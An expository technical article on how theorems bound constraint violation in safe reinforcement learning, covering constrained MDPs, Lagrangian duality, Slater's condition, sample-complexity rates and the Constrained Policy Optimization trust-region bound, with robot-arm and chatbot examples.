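# Bounds on constraint violation in safe reinforcement learning, and whether they hold for language models

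## What a bound on constraint violation says

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to make decisions by trial and error. The machine observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called a cost, which measures harm, and aims to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. A bound on constraint violation is a theorem about how far a learned system can exceed that limit. These theorems differ in what they cover, so two methods advertised as having "guaranteed safety" may guarantee very different things.

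*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a new product, where some movements could damage the plant or hurt people nearby. The state is the position of the arm, the parts and the people. An action is a command to the motors. The reward might be one point per finished unit, and the cost one point for every moment in which the arm moves fast within reach of a person. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The threshold d is the highest expected total cost that the factory will accept over one episode, which is one run from start to finish, such as a shift.

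The same framework applies to a chatbot. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, the reward measures how helpful the response is, and the cost measures how harmful it is. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this as an emerging use of the field, which trains a language model to avoid toxic or discriminatory text without making it useless.

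The robot's costs add up over time, and many papers weight them with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A chatbot that gives a single response has only one step, so discounting doesn't change its cost.

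### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward r, a cost c, a discount factor γ and a threshold d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a policy π, write the expected total reward and cost as

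R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E averages over everything random: the starting state, the policy's choices and the way the environment responds. The problem is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, and the violation of a policy is

max{0, C(π) − d}.

If the arm's expected cost is 0.13 against a threshold of 0.10, the violation is 0.03. If the expected cost is 0.07, the violation is zero, not minus 0.03. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own threshold. Some papers instead require a safety score g to be at least b, which is the same problem with c = −g and d = −b.

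The usual reference for the framework is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others under limits. Typical quantities are delays, losses and throughput. Derman and Veinott had already published an algorithm for a version with long-run average costs in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972).

### An average, a chance, or every episode

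C(π) is an average, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still produce seriously harmful responses. For example, a chatbot with threshold 0 might give harmless responses with cost −1 on 90% of prompts, and responses with cost +9, such as instructions that get somebody hurt, on the other 10%. Its expected cost is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, so it meets the constraint exactly and its violation is zero, even though about 100,000 of every million responses do serious harm.

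Negative costs make this easier to miss, but it also happens without them. If we add 1 to every cost and to the threshold, the same policy has costs of 0 and 10 against a threshold of 1. When costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality bounds the chance of a cost of 10 or more by the expected cost divided by 10. Here that bound is 10%, which is the policy's actual rate. An average constraint therefore does limit rare harms, but only in proportion to the threshold. To lower the bound to one response in a thousand, the designer would have to lower the threshold from 1 to 0.01 (from 0 to −0.99 in the original units).

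Training could well find a policy like the one in the example, because using the credit left over from safe cases can earn more reward. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with a small CMDP that has two states, left and right, and counts only the immediate step. Starting on the right is safe and earns one unit of safety credit. Starting on the left, the agent can stay, which earns no reward and uses no credit, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 and uses one unit of credit. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right in exactly one third of them. That uses 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 units of credit per episode on average, which is all the credit earned from starts on the right. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) proves a related result for long-run averages. When the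 constraint can be met, some best policy is either a fixed rule or a mixture of two fixed rules, with the rule picked at each step by tossing a biased coin.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how much outcomes can vary when only the average damage is limited. An agent can go left as often as it likes, gaining one unit of reward and one of damage each time, until it goes right and stops. Under a hard limit of 5 on the damage, the resulting policy always goes left five times and then stops. If the limit of 5 applies to the average instead, the resulting policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Both policies have an expected damage of 5, but under the randomised one about a third of episodes exceed 5, about 16% reach 10, and one in 38 reaches 20.

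For some problems, the average is the wrong quantity to limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. A car that uses less than a full battery on average may still regularly run out on the way. The driver needs a limit on the probability of a bad episode, which is called a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues note that chance constraints over a whole episode are hard to handle directly, so researchers often replace them with a limit on an average that implies them. They do this by defining the cost as the number of unsafe states visited in an episode. The probability of at least one visit is never more than the expected number of visits, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 keeps the probability of an unsafe episode below 1%.

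*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and aerial robots, uses a version of this with threshold 0. To limit the chance of an unsafe run to p over T + 1 steps, it assigns a penalty of 1 − p/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −p/(T + 1) to each safe one. This limit holds exactly without discounting. Discounting gives less weight to harms late in a run, so the chance may exceed p by an amount of order pT(1 − γ).

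A bound on the expected number of unsafe steps also bounds the chance of an unsafe episode, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the arm enters an unsafe region in 1% of episodes and then stays there for 50 steps. The chance of an unsafe episode is 1%, but the expected count is 0.5, so a designer who accepts a 1% chance but requires a count below 0.01 will reject an acceptable policy. Averaging over time steps can instead accept a policy that is unsafe in too many episodes. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that a high average probability of being in a safe state is necessary for a safe run but not sufficient. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 99%, independently, only about 37% of runs are safe throughout.

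The strictest constraint requires every episode to stay under the threshold with probability one. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, remarks that often no policy can satisfy this version. For example, no policy is feasible if motor noise always leaves a small chance that a robot arm overshoots. Wachi and colleagues observe that when a feasible policy does exist, it usually earns less reward.

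### Which policies, and with what certainty

Training produces a sequence of policies, and a bound may cover all of them or only the last. The difference matters a lot if the robot arm learns on the factory floor, because the people nearby are exposed to every policy. A chatbot trained on stored prompts, without users, can do harm mostly after release, so the final policy matters most. Some theorems bound only the violation of an average or a random mixture of all the policies from training. The final policy's violation may be well above the threshold even when the mixture's is below it.

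Achiam and colleagues bound the expected cost of each new policy by the cost limit d plus a margin that grows with the size of the update. They call this near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration. Wachi and colleagues list the same algorithm as having no safety guarantee during or after training, presumably because they did not count a guarantee with a margin.

*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) proves "zero constraint violation" once the number of training episodes is large enough. This violation is summed over all episodes, so safe episodes offset unsafe ones. If 500 episodes exceed the threshold by 2 and another 500 fall below it by 2, the cumulative violation is zero, but the positive violation, which adds up only the excesses, is 1,000.

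Chance enters a bound in two ways. C(π) averages over the variation in cost from one episode to the next, but the policy itself also depends on which training data happened to be collected. The failure probability δ covers only this second kind of chance. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays at or below d for the policy in every training episode and for the final policy. With δ = 0.01, there is at least a 98% chance that all of these policies meet the average constraint. Any of them can still exceed d in a single episode, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the expected cost can exceed d in the remaining 2% of cases. A bound in expectation over the data is weaker still, since an expected violation of 0.01 is compatible with one training run in a hundred ending in a violation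 of 1.

### The true cost or an estimate

A learner never observes C(π) directly. It estimates it from samples, a model of the environment, or a learned substitute for the cost, so a policy can satisfy the estimated constraint while violating the real one. In the setting of Vignola and colleagues, the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics. Their algorithm draws many candidate models of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened threshold under all of them. They compared this with a version that used only the average model. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the average-model version broke the limit during training and the full method did not. The pattern was the same on a remote-controlled race car, where the average-model version had higher costs.

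For a chatbot, the cost is an estimate, since no instrument measures harm. Suppose a learned cost model gives −1 to 2% of responses whose true cost is 9, and scores the rest correctly. Each mistake understates the cost by 10, so the true average is 0.2 higher than the measured one. A policy whose average learned cost is exactly at the threshold then has a true violation of 0.2, which a theorem about the learned cost does not account for.

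### What "mild" means

Each of these results depends on assumptions that papers often call "mild" or "standard". A mild assumption is one that holds for most of the mathematical objects used in the field, or one that earlier papers also made. Vignola and colleagues call two of their conditions mild because common choices of model satisfy them. Wei and colleagues call Slater's condition, that some policy meets the constraint with some margin, standard because much of the literature uses it. Neither usage means that anyone has checked that the condition holds for a particular robot or chatbot.

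Three questions about a bound's assumption are more useful than the bound's label: whether the assumption is plausible for the system in question, whether anybody can check it, and how the bound degrades when the assumption is nearly false.

Vignola and colleagues assume that the true dynamics differ from a prior model by a smooth function whose size, in a suitable norm, is at most a known number B, which the user has to supply. This assumption is plausible for a swinging pendulum but less so for an arm that strikes a table, because impacts are abrupt. No finite set of test runs can confirm B, because the bound has to hold for every state and action, including those that nobody has tried.

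The third test matters here because a cautious user would pick a large B, and the number of candidate models the theorem requires grows like exp(n(B²/2 + φ)), where n is the number of state dimensions and φ measures how hard it is to land near the true dynamics by random sampling. With n = 2, φ = 5 and δ = 0.05, a B of 3 requires roughly 530 million models, and a B of 6 requires about 3 × 10²⁰. If the true value is 6 and the user supplied 3, the theorem does not apply. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models are enough in practice, which helps the engineer, but the evidence for safety then comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

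When other assumptions fail, the bound weakens more gradually. The chatbot's cost model could be wrong by 0.2 on average, which added 0.2 to the violation the bound allowed. If the error is large enough, the bound becomes vacuous, meaning that it is true but larger than the largest possible violation. For example, if no response can have a cost above 9 and the threshold is 0, a theorem that limits the violation to 12 is correct for every policy, including an untrained one.

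## How slack in the constraint yields a violation bound

Theorems about violation usually begin by folding the constraint into the reward. Suppose a learner pays λ for each unit of expected cost above the threshold and receives λ for each unit below it. The objective becomes

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

L is the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, because the term λd doesn't depend on the policy.

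A small example has one state, one step and two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. For a chatbot, A could be answering a borderline question and B declining it. If a policy picks A with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best policy that meets the constraint picks each action half the time and has an expected reward of 0.5.

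With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the objective is p − λ(p − 0.5). The best policy always picks action A when λ is below 1, because A then adds more reward than penalty, and always picks B when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, every policy scores 0.5.

Let D(λ) be the highest value of L over all policies when the multiplier is λ, and let R* be the highest reward of any policy that meets the constraint. D(λ) is never below R*, because the best allowed policy has a cost of at most d, so the λ term never lowers its score. Strong duality means that the minimum of D equals R*, and λ* is a multiplier that attains this minimum. In the example, D(λ) is 1 − λ/2 up to λ = 1 and λ/2 after that. Its minimum, at λ* = 1, is 0.5, which equals R*.

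Strong duality means that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value, but a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* can still violate the constraint. At λ* = 1, always picking A scores as well on the Lagrangian as the equal mixture, but violates the constraint by 0.5. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* against fixing λ and treating the problem as unconstrained, a mistake known as the "scalarization fallacy".

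A primal-dual method avoids this by adjusting the multiplier λ during training. λ starts at 0. In each round, the policy picks the best action for the current λ, and the method then adds 0.1 × (C(π) − d) to λ. The policy picks A for 20 rounds while λ rises to 1, then alternates between the two actions. Over 1,000 rounds it picks A 510 times, so a policy drawn at random from these rounds has an expected cost of 0.51 and a violation of 0.01. The final policy alone has a violation of either 0.5 or zero, depending on when training stops.

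### Why strong duality holds

The standard theory guarantees strong duality for convex problems, in which the average of two allowed solutions is also allowed. But in a CMDP, averaging the action probabilities of two allowed policies can produce a policy that is not allowed, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*.

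Suppose the factory arm first chooses whether to extend, and once extended it moves either fast, at a cost of 1, or slowly, at no cost. One policy always extends and then moves slowly. Another never extends, but would move fast if it were extended. Both have an expected cost of 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that extends half the time and, when extended, moves fast half the time. Its expected cost is 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.1 it is unsafe even though both original policies are safe.

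We can avoid this difficulty by instead averaging how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The second policy never visits the extended state, so the action it would take there doesn't affect the average. The averaged frequencies are those of a policy that extends half the time and always moves slowly, at a cost of 0.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, build their proof on this fact. They define the visit frequencies

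ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The expected total cost is then the sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Replacing c with r gives the expected total reward. Both are linear in ρ, and the average of any two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable. The CMDP is a linear program in these variables.

Let v(x) be the highest reward available when the threshold is x. Averaging the visit frequencies of the best policies for two thresholds gives a policy that meets the average threshold and earns the average of their rewards. This makes v concave, meaning that it never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Some straight line therefore touches v at d and is nowhere below it. If λ* is the slope of that line, every policy π earns at most R* + λ*(C(π) − d). Hence L(π, λ*) ≤ R* for every policy, so D(λ*) = R*.

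The slope also measures how much extra reward a slightly looser threshold would allow, per unit of loosening. In the example, v(x) = x between 0 and 1, so the slope is 1.

One thing could go wrong. If d were the lowest cost that any policy can reach, the curve would begin at d and the touching line might be vertical. Slater's condition excludes this case by assuming some policy π̄ with room to spare:

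C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ, for some ξ > 0.

Paternain and colleagues prove strong duality under this condition when rewards and costs are bounded. Ding and colleagues treat the result as standard and also trace it to Altman's book.

The proof assumes a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which policies must meet the constraint under the worst case in a range of transition probabilities, and the lowest value of D is strictly above R*. The gap disappears when the range contains only one set of transition probabilities.

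### A ceiling on the price

Slater's condition is one of the easier assumptions in this field to check, because one policy is enough to establish it. An arm that stands still will usually do. For a language model, Wachi, Tran and colleagues suggest a policy that refuses whatever might be unsafe, however unhelpful that makes it. The size of ξ matters as well as its existence, because it limits how high λ* can be:

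R* = D(λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) = R(π̄) + λ*(d − C(π̄)) ≥ R(π̄) + λ*ξ.

The first step is strong duality. The second holds because D(λ*) is the best score of any policy at that price, so it is at least the safe policy's score. The last is Slater's condition. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (R* − R(π̄)) / ξ.

In the example, the safe policy always picks B, so R(π̄) = 0 and ξ = 0.5. The ceiling is (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = 1, which equals λ*. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives the same argument for several constraints, where the ceiling applies to the sum of the multipliers. That version needs a single policy with slack in every constraint.

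R* is unknown before training, but a looser upper bound on λ* doesn't require it. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, two policies can differ by at most H in total reward, so λ* ≤ H/ξ. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, use this bound for environments that change over time. They also consider an alternative assumption that doesn't require Slater's condition. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) caps λ at 2H/ξ because the violation lemma requires a cap of at least 2λ*.

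### The violation lemma

The analysis of a training algorithm often doesn't bound the violation directly. It bounds the reward shortfall plus some weight w times the violation:

R* − R(π) + w V(π) ≤ ε, where V(π) is the violation.

A primal-dual method achieves this by letting the multiplier λ range between 0 and w. If the policy in each round is the best response to the current λ, its score is D(λ), which is at least R*. Over many rounds, the multiplier updates lower the score nearly as much as the best fixed multiplier in hindsight would. That multiplier is w if the mixture π of the policies violates the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. So R* is at most R(π) − w V(π) + ε, which is the combined bound.

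The violation can still exceed ε/w, because a policy that breaks the constraint can earn more than R*, which makes the shortfall negative and offsets part of the violation. For example, always picking A has a shortfall of −0.5 and a violation of 0.5. With w = 1 the two cancel, so the combined error is zero even though the violation is as large as it can be.

The lemma removes this problem with a larger weight. **If w is positive and at least 2λ\*, then V(π) ≤ 2ε/w.**

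To prove it, use λ* to limit what a policy can gain by breaking the constraint. Strong duality gives

R* ≥ L(π, λ*) = R(π) − λ*(C(π) − d) ≥ R(π) − λ*V(π),

so the shortfall R* − R(π) is never less than −λ*V(π). Substituting this into the combined bound leaves

(w − λ*) V(π) ≤ ε.

Since w is at least 2λ*, w − λ* is at least w/2, and the result follows.

In the example, any policy that picks A with probability p above 0.5 has a violation of p − 0.5 and a shortfall of −(p − 0.5). With w = 2, the combined error is 2(p − 0.5) − (p − 0.5) = p − 0.5. The lemma limits the violation to 2(p − 0.5)/2 = p − 0.5, which is its actual value. The bound is therefore tight and can't be improved without further assumptions.

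Any weight w above λ* would give a bound of ε/(w − λ*), but the bound is loose when w is only slightly above λ*. In the example, w = 1.1 gives a bound of 10ε. A very large weight makes training take longer, because the multiplier must be found within a wider range.

The lemma comes from convex optimisation. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) restated it for CMDPs with episodes of fixed length, and Ding and colleagues proved it for discounted CMDPs. Their proof uses the concavity of v, so it works even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

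### What happens as the slack shrinks

Ding and colleagues also give a bound with explicit constants for a primal-dual method that can compute its gradients exactly. After T rounds, the violation of the average over all rounds is at most

(2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T).

With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, the bound is 600/√T. No violation can exceed 10 in this setting, so the bound is vacuous for the first 3,600 rounds, and it reaches 0.1 after 36 million rounds. If ξ is 0.05 instead, reaching 0.1 takes about 1.6 billion rounds.

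The theorem of Wei and colleagues has a much stricter requirement. Their algorithm is guaranteed to have zero cumulative violation after a number of episodes that grows at least as fast as (1/ξ)⁵, so halving the slack ξ multiplies that number by at least 32. For the two-action example, with ξ = 0.5, their formula requires about 5 × 10³⁸ episodes. This number is large because of the constants in the proof, not because choosing between two actions is hard, but it means the guarantee never takes effect in practice.

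Small slack can also make the problem itself harder. Suppose A costs 0.5 + ξ and B costs 0.5 − ξ, with the same rewards and threshold, so that the original example is the case ξ = 0.5. The best policy still mixes the actions equally and earns 0.5, but λ* is now 1/(2ξ). When ξ = 0.01, λ* is 50, and a learner that overestimates both costs by 0.01 will always pick B, the only action that seems allowed, and earn 0 instead of 0.5. If it underestimates both costs by 0.01, it will always pick A and exceed the threshold by 0.01.

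When ξ reaches zero, the upper bound on λ* disappears. Suppose B has a cost of exactly 0.5 and A has a cost of 1. Only the policy that always picks B meets the constraint, and every value from 2 upwards is a valid λ*. For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, linear programming theory still guarantees that some finite λ* exists, but the slack no longer limits its size.

Small slack doesn't always make the multiplier λ* large. With the original costs of 1 and 0, lowering the threshold to 0.01 also lowers ξ to 0.01, but λ* is still 1. The safe policy gives up only 0.01 of reward, so the upper bound on λ*, (R* − R(π̄))/ξ, is also 1. The cruder bound H/ξ is 100, and an algorithm that relies on it will search a far wider range of multipliers than it needs to.

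If costs cannot be negative, the slack ξ cannot exceed the threshold d. Setting a low d to make rare harms rarer therefore leaves little slack and weakens every bound that depends on 1/ξ.

### The sample cost of exact feasibility

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much more data a learner needs if it may not violate the constraint at all. Their learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It must find a policy whose reward is within ε of R*. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, and let ξ be the largest slack that any policy achieves. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner needs

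|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples if it may violate the constraint by up to ε, and

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ ξ² ε²) samples if it may not violate it at all.

The first number is the same as for an unconstrained problem. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the second, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ξ in the worst case. Both guarantees hold with high probability and apply to a random mixture of the policies from training.

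The ratio of the two numbers is 1/((1 − γ)ξ)². When each step costs at most 1, (1 − γ)ξ is the slack as a fraction of the largest possible total cost. Exact feasibility takes 400 times as many samples if that fraction is 5%, and 40,000 times as many if it is 0.5%.

The extra factor comes from the Lagrange multiplier λ*. To ensure it meets the true constraint, the learner uses a threshold slightly below d, with a margin m that covers its estimation error. This tightening can reduce reward by about λ*m, and λ* can be as high as 1/((1 − γ)ξ). To lose no more than about ε, the learner must keep m near ε(1 − γ)ξ and estimate the costs to that accuracy. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ξ in the first formula gives the second.

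In the two-action example with ξ = 0.01, tightening the threshold lowers the reward by 50 times the amount of tightening. A learner that can give up at most 0.05 in reward can therefore tighten the threshold by at most 0.001, and estimating a cost to within 0.001 takes 2,500 times as many samples as estimating it to within 0.05.

A learner that is allowed to violate the constraint slightly can instead loosen the threshold by a fraction of ε. This creates slack of about that size even if the original problem has almost none, which is why ξ is absent from the first formula. The learner doesn't need to know ξ in advance for the second formula either. Vaswani and colleagues show that, in their setting, the learner can estimate ξ to within a factor of 2 using about |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ξ²) further samples, so smaller slack takes more samples to estimate.

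Later work, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), removes the simulator and considers a learner that can only run episodes of H steps from the start, as a real robot would. The learner needs about |S||A|H³/ε² episodes if the policy it returns may violate the constraint by ε, and |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ξ²) if that policy may not violate it at all. These match the simulator rates, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). Even in the second case, the policies the learner runs during training may exceed the threshold. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same factor of 1/ξ² for long-run averages.

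When there are several constraints and a small violation is allowed, the formula in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) equals the first formula times the number of constraints.

Rates that grow with the number of states, |S|, are of little use for a chatbot, which has far more possible prompts than anyone could sample. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, replace |S| with the number of features, k, for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in those features. If the learner may violate the constraint by ε, about k²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples are enough. This result is reliable only to the extent that the linearity assumption holds.

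*Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) also improves the dependence on ε, from 1/ε² to about 1/(Δ₀ε), when a violation of ε is acceptable. Here Δ₀ measures how clearly the best corner of the linear program is better than the others. However, the bound depends much more heavily on the number of states. For a problem without constraints, where the paper gives the full formula, |S|⁴ replaces |S|. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, the new bound is smaller than the older one only when ε is below about a ten-millionth of Δ₀, even before logarithms are included.

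None of these improvements removes the penalty for small slack when the constraint must hold exactly. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, find the same penalty under the stricter requirement that the expected cost stay within the threshold in every training episode. Their learner starts from a known safe policy with slack ξ₀, which may be much smaller than the largest achievable slack ξ. Over T episodes, the total reward it gives up grows as √T/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ), and they prove that no algorithm meeting the requirement can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. A very cautious starting policy therefore reduces only the second term, which doesn't grow with T.

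## Bounding the violation of a single policy update

The primal-dual bound of Ding and colleagues applies to the average over all rounds of training, not to the policy in any particular round. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, bounds the violation of each update by limiting how far the new policy can move from the previous one. Their theorem bounds the new policy's expected cost from the old policy's behavior, which is useful because the new policy has not yet acted.

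### From the old policy's data to the new policy's cost

Let π be the current policy and π′ the next one. U(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards under π, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. The cost advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − U(s) is the extra expected cost of taking action a once and then going back to π. In every state, the advantage averages to zero over actions chosen by π.

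The derivation starts from the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

C(π′) − C(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from ρ′ and a from π′.

Here ρ′(s) is the share of discounted time that π′ spends in state s. The proof uses the fact that A(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of c(sₜ, aₜ) + γU(sₜ₊₁) − U(sₜ). When this expression is multiplied by γᵗ and summed over an episode run under π′, all the U terms cancel except −U(s₀), which leaves the total discounted cost minus U(s₀). The total discounted cost averages to C(π′), and U(s₀) averages to C(π).

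The identity is exact, but nobody can sample from ρ′ without running the new policy. CPO therefore replaces ρ′ with ρ, the old policy's frequencies, and uses the surrogate cost

S(π′) = C(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from ρ and a from π′.

This replacement can make the surrogate badly underestimate the cost. Suppose the earlier arm chooses whether to extend and then whether to move fast, where moving fast while extended incurs a cost of 1, and ignore discounting. The old policy extends in 1% of episodes and always moves slowly. The new one extends in half of them and always moves fast, so its expected cost is 0.5. The surrogate still gives the extended state a weight of 1%, so it predicts a cost of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.1, the new policy would satisfy the surrogate constraint but violate the true one by 0.4.

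To bound this error, let ε be the largest expected cost advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring its sign. Replacing ρ′ with ρ changes the result by at most

ε/(1 − γ) × Σₛ |ρ′(s) − ρ(s)|.

The next step limits how far the visits can shift. The total variation TV(s) is half the sum, over actions, of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities in state s. It is 0.07 if one policy picks an action half the time and the other picks it 57% of the time. A different choice in one state changes where the system is at the next step, and in the worst case the two policies' paths never come together again. Later steps have weights γ, γ² and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This gives

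Σₛ |ρ′(s) − ρ(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × (average of TV(s) over ρ).

Trust-region methods limit the KL divergence rather than the total variation because a simple quadratic formula approximates the KL divergence well for small policy changes. In a given state, KL(π′‖π) is the average of log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) over actions drawn from π′. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). For the 57% and 50% policies, the KL divergence is about 0.0098, which gives a bound of 0.070, almost exactly the true total variation. Since the square root is concave, the inequality also holds when TV and KL are each replaced by their averages over states.

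CPO chooses the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most Δ. Policies that meet the second condition form the trust region. Their average total variation is at most √(Δ/2), and putting the steps together gives

**C(π′) ≤ d + √(2Δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².**

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because costs add up over time, and the other because a change in the state can persist. The factor γ makes the excess zero for a chatbot that gives a single response, because the policy then doesn't affect which prompt it receives.

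In the arm example, a limit of 0.01 on the KL divergence of the first decision would allow the new policy to extend in at most about 2.7% of episodes. Even if it always moved fast after that, its expected cost would be at most 0.027.

Kakade and Langford's bound covered only mixtures of the old policy with a greedier one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) extended it to general stochastic policies, using the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state. Achiam and colleagues replaced that maximum with an average over the states the old policy visits, which a learner can estimate from samples.

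### How large the excess can be

The table assumes costs between 0 and 1 per step and sets ε to 0.1.

| γ | Highest possible total cost | Excess the bound allows at Δ = 0.01 | Δ needed for an excess of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 560 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At γ = 0.9 the bound is informative, although an excess of 1.3 out of 10 would be a lot in a factory. At γ = 0.99 and above, the bound is vacuous. Lowering Δ enough to fix this makes learning very slow. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the step size, so at γ = 0.99 the learner needs about 140 updates to move as far as it would in a single update with Δ = 0.01.

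The value ε = 0.1 isn't pessimistic either. Suppose an action leaves the arm stuck among people, at a cost of 1 in every later step. At γ = 0.99, the action's advantage is about 99, so a new policy has an ε of about 0.1 if it takes that action with probability 0.001 in just one state.

ε does shrink as the policies get closer, and the older form of the bound makes use of this. As *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, the penalty is proportional to the square of the largest total variation in any state, still divided by (1 − γ)². If no action has an advantage above 1 in size, and the KL limit holds in every state, an excess of at most 1 at γ = 0.99 needs a Δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times larger than the value in the table. But CPO limits only the average. With Δ = 0.01, the KL divergence can be as high as 10 in a state that accounts for a thousandth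 of the old policy's visits, so the new policy may behave completely differently there.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the classical theory justifies a trust region with a radius proportional to (1 − γ)/γ, so when γ is 1 the region contains only the old policy. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that trust-region methods nevertheless work best in experiments when γ is close to 1, where the classical bound fails to justify them. It derives bounds that stay finite as γ approaches 1.

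Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight, but only in the sense that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical. They also show that the error comes from using the old policy's values U. The formula would be exact with the new policy's values, but calculating those for every candidate policy takes too much compute.

### What the algorithm leaves out

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would never exceed the threshold. It adds the excess term to the surrogate cost and requires the sum to be at most d. If the current policy is safe, leaving it unchanged meets this requirement, so a safe starting policy leads only to safe policies. However, the steps are tiny. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a policy with an expected cost 5 below the threshold could change by a KL divergence of only about 10⁻⁵, even if the change left its surrogate cost the same. CPO drops the term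 to allow larger steps, so its updates can exceed the threshold by up to the excess in the theorem.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the advantages exactly and solves the update problem exactly, and that some policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint. The implementation guarantees none of these conditions.

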